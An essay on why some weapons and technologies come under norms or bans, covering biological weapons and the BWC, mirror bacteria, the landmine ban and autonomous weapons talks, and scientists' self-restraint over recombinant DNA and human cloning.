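After the gas attacks of the First World War, governments wrote part of this taboo into the Geneva Protocol of 1925. It mainly concerned gas, but Poland proposed adding "bacteriological methods of warfare", which hardly any army possessed at the time. The Protocol describes the use of gas in war as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilised world". Leonard Cole quotes these words in *The Poison Weapons Taboo* (1998) and complains that specialists often leave out moral repugnance when they try to explain why armies so rarely use such weapons.

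The Protocol banned only use in war. As ATSU, an American health sciences university, points out, states could still research, manufacture and stockpile the weapons, and nobody checked whether they complied. Many also reserved the right to retaliate in kind, so in practice they had promised only not to use the weapons first. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) nevertheless credits the agreement with upholding the norm through serious challenges. The worst of these came from Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Its army spread disease in Chinese towns in the 1930s and 1940s and killed thousands of people. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union also worked on biological weapons, so revulsion was evidently not enough to stop governments from preparing to use them.

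### Why Nixon gave the weapons up

The American army started its programme in 1943 at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the programme had succeeded after 25 years of effort by the time President Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile and kept only defensive research.

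Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had already encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against developing biological weapons. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) describes how Henry Kissinger, whom Nixon had asked to review the issue, ran into Meselson at an airport and consulted him. The National Security Council then agreed overwhelmingly that the weapons were unnecessary. The foundation exists to promote Nixon's legacy, but other accounts also give Meselson an important role.

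Meselson's main argument to officials was the strategic one that perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States, which already had nuclear weapons that few countries could afford. Officials also considered biological weapons unpredictable, since they depend on the weather, act slowly and may infect the side that uses them. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered the president saying that the United States would answer any germ attack with nuclear weapons.

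Governments did not agree to ban the possession of chemical weapons until 1993, two decades after they gave up biological ones. Moral revulsion alone can't explain that gap, because the same taboo and the same Protocol cover both. Military judgement also differed, since armies thought gas was useful on a battlefield and valued germs less.

But the military judgement depended on more than the weapons themselves. American tests had gone well, and Soviet generals, who had just as little need for an alternative to nuclear weapons, went on to want far more biological ones. Revulsion also affects what a weapon is worth to an army, because officers have little reason to spend their budget on something that no president is likely to let them use. Most plausibly, disgust made biological weapons less valuable, and their low value then made them easy to renounce. The petitioners gave Nixon a reason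 to give them up, but he also thought he could do without them.

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and negotiations moved quickly after Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical weapons at the same time, but dropped this demand in 1971. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

### The Soviet programme

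The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and was one of the three governments that kept its official copies. In the next two years, its leaders secretly expanded their biological weapons programme. Some prominent Soviet biologists encouraged them, arguing that new genetic methods had military uses. Military money was also a way to revive a field that Stalin's government had crippled. Defectors later said that tens of thousands of people worked in the programme at its height in the 1980s. The Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* calls the programme "enormous", and it was far larger than the American one that Nixon had closed.

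The Soviet programme was easier to hide than a nuclear one. Much of the work took place in the institutes of Biopreparat, a new organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines for civilians, and did make some. Weapons research needs much the same equipment as vaccine research, so satellite photographs of the buildings proved little. The army's laboratories were in closed compounds. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and the KGB gave them cover stories for the rest. Many of those who knew the truth believed the Americans were cheating too.

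The secret nearly came out in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized the hospital records. When rumours reached the West, the American government asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials repeated the story about meat. Meselson, who was advising the American government, thought the story was plausible. American officials then damaged their own credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia. Their evidence was a "yellow rain" that Meselson and others argued was mostly bee droppings.

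Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, finally exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to Paris. He told British intelligence how large the programme was and that its civilian work was a cover. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev because they did not want to weaken him. In January 1991, he let their experts visit four Biopreparat sites, where staff evaded many of their questions.

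Later that year, a Soviet delegation that included Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, toured American sites in return. Alibekov concluded that the Americans had no offensive programme. He emigrated to the United States in 1992 and, under the name Ken Alibek, publicly described the weapons programme he had helped to build. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered an end to the work.

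Meselson went to Sverdlovsk that year with a team of researchers. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax. The team also worked out where victims had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound, which ruled out the meat as the source.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in September 1992 to visit one another's sites, but Western experts never got into the Russian military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Russia says it has ended its biological weapons programme, but American governments have continued to doubt this.

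Soviet leaders broke the rule against possession for about seventeen years after ratifying the treaty, and their reputation hardly suffered because so few people knew. The law didn't restrain them either. Conscience had some effect, but late and on very few people. Pasechnik said he had come to feel horror at his work, but thousands of his colleagues stayed. As far as anyone has established, the Soviet Union never used these weapons in war, so the older, simpler norm against use survived the violation of the newer norm against possession.

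### Why nobody inspects

The negotiators of 1972 left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory. Western governments didn't insist, because they had just decided the weapons were of little use. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but the Arms Control Association points out that any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first formal complaint in 2022, about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate.

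Inspections would also be harder than they are for nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspectors can check whether any plutonium is missing, but there is little point in weighing germs, because a few can quickly multiply into many. A government can also destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and replace it after they leave.

After the Soviet revelations, many governments wanted a system of checks. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. A new international organisation would have investigated suspicions. By 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. The United States rejected it that July and objected to the whole approach, so no later draft could have satisfied the Americans. They argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence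 secrets and drug companies' trade secrets.

The United States bore most of the blame, but countries also disagreed about restrictions on the export of biological equipment. Iran and others considered them discriminatory and wanted them ended, while Western exporters considered them essential. The American objection to the visits was also partly sound, since the experts who toured Biopreparat in 1991 couldn't prove much even though they knew from Pasechnik what to look for. Still, regular visits would probably have made a programme of that size riskier and more expensive to hide.

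Members now check one another mainly by exchanging unverified annual reports on their laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine factories. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, a record 113 members submitted reports for 2024.

In 2022 the members set up a working group that could discuss verification again. It decides by consensus, so a single delegation can block it. Its chair is Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly supported his draft report before the August 2026 session, though Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. During the August session, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Meyer asked delegates why they rejected wording in the plenary that they had accepted in informal talks.

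By the end of the week, they had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) quotes an Italian ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warning that without a final agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the export dispute that troubled the talks in 2001 remains unsettled.

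The draft that members could agree to in December would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, but it would not introduce inspectors. On verification, it mostly lists what members should keep discussing.

### Why attacks have been rare

Even without inspections, biological weapons have not become common. Richard Guthrie, the independent analyst who writes the CBW Events reports, gives the convention a major part of the credit. This is hard to test, because governments that already thought the weapons unreliable might have chosen not to develop them even without a treaty, though the treaty did let them make that choice with somewhat less worry about their neighbours.

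It is harder to explain why terrorists, who sign no treaties, have seldom used biological weapons. Biologists have published a great deal about dangerous diseases, but reading a paper isn't enough to be able to do the work. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that even well-funded state programmes struggled when they lost experienced staff or when secrecy kept their teams from learning from each other.

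Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, repeatedly tried to carry out biological attacks in the early 1990s, but no one is known to have died in any of them. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The main exception is the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, and that case also suggests that biological attacks require skill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for years at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died before any trial, and a panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove his guilt.

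Ivins would also have had ready access to the material, unlike most people. Many countries require laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs to register and to limit who may enter, but some of these germs also occur in nature, where no government can restrict access to them.

Scientists' refusal probably helps, but it is the hardest of these barriers to measure. A group that needs experienced biologists has fewer to recruit if nearly all of them find the work disgusting. Yet the American and Soviet programmes had no trouble recruiting. Scientists who would never join a cult were willing to make weapons for a government, especially when the work was secret and they were told the enemy was doing the same.

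These barriers may be getting lower. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Matt Field reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many hurdles to developing a bioweapon with AI remain, but one expert told him to expect a much riskier situation within a year unless somebody intervenes.

### Mirror life

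In December 2024, a group of scientists asked their colleagues not to build mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

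Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to recognise it. If a mirror bacterium escaped from a laboratory, it could spread among people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists set out the danger in *Science* and in a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal and changed their minds because of their own analysis. One was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

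Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the case against building one rests on inference from known biology. Such a bacterium would find less food that it could digest. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports that, according to British government advisers, the reversed molecules that might help it evade the immune system could also make it worse at infecting cells. The 38 people who wrote the warning asked that nobody build mirror bacteria until there is convincing evidence that they are safe. This is a moratorium in the same form as the Statement on Superintelligence, and it leaves open whether building a mirror bacterium would still be wrong if it proved harmless.

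The authors estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that this ability "is growing", because laboratories have built several of the parts, including mirror enzymes (quoted in BBC Science Focus).

The response has been fast for a technology that nobody has. Some of the authors now hold meetings through a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they don't believe anyone is still trying to create mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for it. ECOticias names the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy among them, and says UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. The Institut Pasteur held a conference in Paris in June 2025, and another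 took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026. The US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In July, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life.

Governments have done less. The BWC would forbid a mirror bacterium built as a weapon, but not one built out of scientific curiosity. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* ("Mirror life") reports that American policy documents now mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing restrictions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulating the technologies needed to build a mirror cell. NTI wants suppliers of specialised materials and design software to screen their customers.

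The norm against making mirror bacteria has so far required very little sacrifice. No company sells them, and only a few laboratories could work towards them. Individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body and may make good drugs, remain acceptable. A few researchers gave up the goal of making the bacteria, much as biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, but nobody has yet had a strong reason to break the norm.

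At meetings in 2025, participants agreed that a living mirror microbe would be dangerous but disagreed about how to treat the research leading up to it. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the machinery with which cells make proteins, could help chemists produce useful drugs but would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. A norm against only the finished organism would let laboratories build most of what it needs, while extending the norm to the ribosome would require some scientists to give up work they want to do and that someone may want to fund.

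## Landmines, and the attempt to repeat the ban for autonomous weapons

Biologists gave up mirror bacteria before anyone had built any. Campaigners against antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them, had a much harder task because most armies already owned the mines and more than fifty countries had made them. The cheapest cost about three dollars, and guerrillas could make their own. Yet the campaign won a complete ban within about five years, and since 2013 many of the same people have been trying to win one for weapons that choose their own targets.

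### The road to Ottawa

In the 1980s and early 1990s, Red Cross surgeons and aid workers in Cambodia, Afghanistan and Angola kept treating farmers and children who had lost legs to mines, often years after the fighting had moved on. In October 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. They included Human Rights Watch, the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Handicap International, which fitted artificial limbs. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated the campaign, which grew to about a thousand organisations in some sixty countries.

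Each national campaign chose its own methods, but all demanded a total ban on using, making, stockpiling and trading the mines. Survivors did much of the persuading. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian former soldier who had lost both legs to a mine, travelled to conferences in his wheelchair to speak to diplomats. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of television cameras.

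The International Committee of the Red Cross, which usually prefers quiet diplomacy, called for a ban in 1994 and later ran advertisements supporting one. In 1996 it also challenged the military case for mines by publishing a study of 26 conflicts by a retired British brigadier, who found no case in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome. That April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

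Official talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In May 1996 they agreed only to restrict some mines, for example by requiring that metal detectors could find them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to a meeting in Ottawa. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised his guests by asking them to come back by December 1997 to sign a treaty.

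Austria drafted the text, Belgium hosted a preparatory conference, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other things, and stayed out when the other governments refused. In December, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. Williams and the campaign shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

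Negotiating outside the CCW left the treaty without the largest military powers, as Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. Its supporters preferred a strict rule among willing countries to a weak one for everybody, and hoped that stigma would influence the rest.

### What the ban achieved

The campaign publishes a yearly report, the Landmine Monitor, to check whether governments comply with the treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), the latest edition lists 162 members of the treaty. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared all their known minefields. Fifteen countries outside the treaty still make antipersonnel mines or reserve the right to, and five of them appear to be actively producing or developing them.

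The casualty figures are harder to interpret. In the mid-1990s campaigners often cited a rough estimate of 26,000 victims a year. The Monitor's count fell to about 4,700 in 2022 and then rose to 6,929 in 2025, the most since 2020. Civilians made up at least 84% of the casualties in 2025. These totals include casualties from other explosives left over from wars. Landmine Monitor (2025) attributed 1,540 casualties in 2024 to factory-made antipersonnel mines and 2,077 to improvised mines, which armed groups mostly build themselves. A treaty between governments has little influence over such groups, although dozens of them have signed a similar pledge with a Swiss organisation, Geneva Call.

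Some countries outside the treaty also changed their behaviour. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, and in the three decades after the Gulf War it is known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Congress passed the export moratorium in the same month that the campaign began, so the treaty can't have caused it, but the Vietnam veterans' group had lobbied for it. In the 2010s the Monitor usually found only a handful of governments laying new mines, and most of the countries on its 2025 list of producers were not known to be making any.

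This restraint was weakest in countries fighting serious wars. Russia has used the mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Both sides in Myanmar's civil war lay them, and nearly two-thirds of the country's townships now have some contamination, according to a Monitor co-author cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The United States sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. In 2026 the investigative group Bellingcat suggested, based on satellite images, that American aircraft had dropped mines in Iran. The White House would not comment.

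### Why five members left

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, the first countries to do so. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, and all five were out by late February 2026. According to UN News (2025), the five, which are the only European Union members that border Russia, said that its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had dramatically changed their security. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18.

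At least two of the countries leaving the treaty already plan to acquire new mines. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit a five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's purchase alone would equal about a quarter of all the mines treaty members have destroyed.

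Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty delays the withdrawal of any country at war until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty, which Human Rights Watch says is unlawful. It has since made and used antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones. The rule against withdrawing during a war did not stop a country fighting for its survival from abandoning the ban.

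The withdrawals suggest that these governments had considered mines unnecessary rather than unthinkable, and changed their minds when Russia looked more dangerous. Finland is the clearest example. Its army valued mines for defending a long border, and the country joined the treaty only in 2012, after holding out for more than a decade. It is unclear whether mines would help much today. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, asks how they could protect anyone against drones, and thinks the governments want to show voters that they are doing something.

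The mine ban has done better than the five departures suggest, judged by Tannenwald's test of whether a rule survives being broken. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during a conflict, after years of citing its security situation as a reason not to, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). So far the norm has given way mainly where governments fear an invasion or are already at war, which is also when armies most want mines.

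### Thirteen years of talks about killer robots

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. By that description, a landmine is a very crude autonomous weapon, since nobody decides who will step on it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams among its founders. It had 75 member organisations by 2018, according to Mercado Militar's *Potencias bloquean conversaciones formales sobre los "robots asesinos"* ("Powers block formal talks on 'killer robots'"), and now has more than 300.

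Governments took up the subject quickly, but in the CCW, the forum that the landmine campaigners had abandoned. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings and set up a formal group of experts a few years later. By 2018 they still had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, and 26 countries supported a complete ban. In 2021 Russia, the United States and others blocked the start of treaty negotiations. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports that campaigners responded by calling for a separate process like the one in Ottawa. Diplomats answered that a ban would be of little use if the countries developing the weapons stayed away.

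Support for a treaty has grown a great deal since then. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted more than 120 countries in favour of one. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to call for negotiations, though such a vote does not oblige any country to negotiate. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. China was one of nine countries that abstained. According to a French analyst in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'"), China says it would support binding rules "when conditions have matured".

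The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Their experts had already agreed on the elements of a possible agreement, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Belgium, proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). After a night of argument over a few words, the delegates gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

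The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Max Tegmark's complaint that states had agreed only to talk about the issue "for the 14th year". Nakamitsu has a point, because the mandate now refers to an instrument and leaves a treaty possible. But the CCW still decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

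The willing countries can still negotiate elsewhere, as they did in the Ottawa process and again when they adopted a treaty against cluster munitions in 2008. The diplomats' objection from 2021 also applied to landmines, yet the mine ban reduced production and trade. It worked partly because countries that had made mines signed it, including Britain, France, Belgium and Italy, which had been one of the largest exporters. To have a comparable effect, a treaty on autonomous weapons would need members with serious programmes to develop such weapons.

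### Why the method has not worked again

The biggest difference is that campaigners are trying to ban autonomous weapons just as armies are learning to rely on them. By 1996, campaigners against landmines could quote generals who thought mines were dispensable, but few generals would say this about autonomy today. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without the link is more likely to hit its target. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that such weapons are already in use and spreading fast.

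A mine is also easier to define than an autonomous weapon. The Ottawa treaty covers any mine designed to explode from "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", and an inspector can tell from the fuse whether a device fits. Autonomy is a matter of degree and often depends on software. The same drone may wait for an operator's approval in one mode and attack by itself in another, and an outsider can't tell by looking at it which mode its owner uses. Since around 1980, warships have also carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and their navies want to keep them. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* ("International community fails to outlaw so-called killer robots") adds that civilians use AI too, so it is unclear how far restrictions should reach.

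The campaigners have responded by narrowing their demand. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The Red Cross takes a similar position and uses the phrase "anti-personnel autonomous weapons", which recalls the mine ban. The narrower ban would exempt the ships' guns, but compliance would still be hard to verify, because it depends on what the software does at the moment of attack.

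Landmine survivors knew what had injured them, and the campaign could bring them to conferences. Someone hit by a drone usually can't know whether a person approved the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always settle the question either. In 2021 UN investigators reported that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a data link had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya, but they did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or that anyone had died. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to use fictional victims instead, as in *Slaughterbots*, a short film released by the Future of Life Institute in 2017 in which swarms of tiny drones murder students.

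But visible victims may not be essential. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, although no army had yet used them in war. The weapon was easy to describe, and the idea of deliberately blinding soldiers was repellent. Armies could also manage without it, and the Pentagon dropped its opposition shortly before the ban. No powerful country cared enough to block consensus. Low military value therefore looks like the most important of the three conditions, followed by a clear definition. The withdrawals from the mine treaty also suggest that military value matters most. Mines were as easy to define in 2025 as in 1997, and their victims were just as visible, but five governments had come to think they needed them.

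### What people in nine countries think

Campaigners often say that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong in itself, however well the machine performs. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested how much this belief influences views of military AI in *Beyond Killer Robots*. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

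Participants rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. To measure principled opposition, the researchers asked participants whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

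The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, and only slightly, at 3.89. People who scored high on principled opposition were no less favourable than others to the six uses taken together. They rated the autonomous system lower, but this link was only about a quarter as strong as the link between support for the system and a belief that AI benefits society.

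These results may slightly understate the moral objection, because the researchers described a defensive system on a battlefield, and people would probably object more to one that hunts its targets. On the other hand, agreeing that a weapon is morally unacceptable is an easier test than consequence insensitivity, because the researchers didn't ask participants to suppose that the machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Earlier work by Horowitz and Maxey, which the paper cites, found that some opposition to autonomous weapons comes from moral conviction and some depends on how well people expect the weapons to work.

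People who saw greater risks from AI, including the loss of human control and threats to humanity's existence, were slightly more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The researchers suggest that these people may want their own army to have a powerful technology because they assume other armies will, or that they may see AI as important for both good and ill. A single survey isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If the first is right, a campaign that convinces people AI is dangerous could also convince some of them that their country needs it.

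## Human cloning and embryo editing: limits that scientists set for themselves

Biologists have several times restricted their own research before any government made them, whereas outsiders had to persuade armies to stop using landmines. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and after 1997 nearly all of them refused to try to clone a human being. In the 2010s they also agreed not to make babies from edited embryos, though one biologist later did.

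### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other members of a National Academy of Sciences committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until they understood the dangers better. As far as anyone knows, they all complied.

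About 140 people, most of them biologists, met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported their conclusion that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards to match the risk. The group sorted experiments into four levels. At the lowest, staff had to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench, while at the highest they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. For riskier work, the group recommended weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Only a few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying the genes for toxins. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American research, issued guidelines on this model in 1976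 and relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

Asilomar required very little restraint, though people often cite it as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments. It applied to a small group of people who mostly knew one another and relied on the same few funders, and nobody was yet selling anything made with recombinant DNA. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which left laboratory safety, a question that further experiments could help to answer. By 1982 a company was selling insulin made with recombinant DNA. The scientists who asked their colleagues in 2024 not to build mirror bacteria want a similar kind of restraint, but probably for much longer.

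### Dolly and the laws against cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell. They had taken the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's DNA, from a sheep's udder cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. A pulse of electricity made the egg develop as if a sperm had fertilised it, and a surrogate ewe carried the embryo. Only one of the 277 eggs they prepared this way produced a lamb.

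Within two weeks President Clinton had barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. His bioethics commission concluded that June that trying to clone a child would be morally unacceptable, mainly because it wasn't safe. It recommended a law that would expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. The Council of Europe added a ban to its bioethics convention in 1998, and dozens of countries passed their own. The United States never passed a federal ban. The House voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not, because the bills would also have banned cloning for research.

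In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists grow a cloned embryo for a few days and then destroy it to extract stem cells. In the early 2000s they hoped to use these cells to make tissue that a patient's body would not reject. Many people who believe that human life begins at conception objected to research cloning at least as strongly as to cloning babies.

The same dispute prevented a treaty. France and Germany proposed one against reproductive cloning at the United Nations in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both kinds. Associated Press' *U.N. Divided* (2005) reports that the countries wanting a total ban always had more votes, but never enough for a binding worldwide agreement. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration urging governments to outlaw all human cloning, which it called "incompatible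 with human dignity" and with protecting human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, and UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) adds that 36 countries were absent.

Few if any of the 34 governments that voted no wanted to allow the cloning of babies. According to the United Nations record, China, India, Belgium and France said they opposed reproductive cloning, and Singapore's delegate described governments as unanimous on this. The British delegate complained that the Assembly had missed an opportunity to ban it by treaty. Supporters of the total ban gave up a binding rule that almost everyone would have accepted for a declaration that did not affect research cloning where it was legal. A few years later, research cloning lost most of its appeal because scientists learned to turn adult skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem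 cells.

### Why nobody has cloned a child

Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human, though some people have claimed to be trying. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelian religious movement, announced a cloned baby girl in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test her DNA. In 2009 the fertility doctor Panayiotis Zavos said he had transferred eleven cloned embryos into four women, none of whom had a lasting pregnancy. The norm against cloning did not restrain these people, so something else must explain their lack of success.

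The obvious obstacle to cloning is technical difficulty. An adult cell has switched off many of the genes that an embryo needs, and the egg has to reset them within hours. The reset is usually incomplete, and the placenta in particular often develops badly. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts the live birth rate for most cloned mammals at 1 to 3%.

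Primates were harder still, and for two decades after Dolly nobody could clone a monkey by the same method. In January 2018, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai announced that they had cloned two monkeys. The table combines their results, as given in Axios' *Remember Dolly?* (2018), with those of two later papers from the same institute, by Liao and colleagues and by Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer*.

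| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, long-tailed macaques, fetal cells | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| 2019, long-tailed macaques, young adult's cells | 325 | 65 | 5 |
| 2024, rhesus macaques, standard method | 484 | 96 | 1, which died within a day |
| 2024, rhesus macaques, replaced placenta cells | 11 | 7 | 1 |

In the last experiment, the researchers took the part of a cloned embryo that becomes the body and put it inside the outer layer of an ordinary embryo, which becomes the placenta. The resulting monkey was healthy and more than two years old when they wrote the paper, but one birth is too few to show that the method is reliable.

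Since monkeys have been cloned, it is hard to argue that cloning a human being is impossible. In 2013 scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them, so the early steps work with human cells too. The remaining step is pregnancy. In the 2018 monkey experiment, six of the 21 surrogates became pregnant and four of those pregnancies failed. At that rate, a doctor would need about ten women for each live baby, and the baby might still die or be disabled. Nobody could find out how to improve these odds in humans without experimenting on women and children.

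But poor odds have not always stopped doctors. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, who developed in vitro fertilisation (IVF), carried out more than a hundred embryo transfers up to 1978 and achieved two births. Women kept volunteering because they badly wanted a child and had no alternative. The comparison isn't exact, since most of the IVF failures were embryos that never implanted, not babies that died. Still, it suggests that people will accept many failures for something they want enough.

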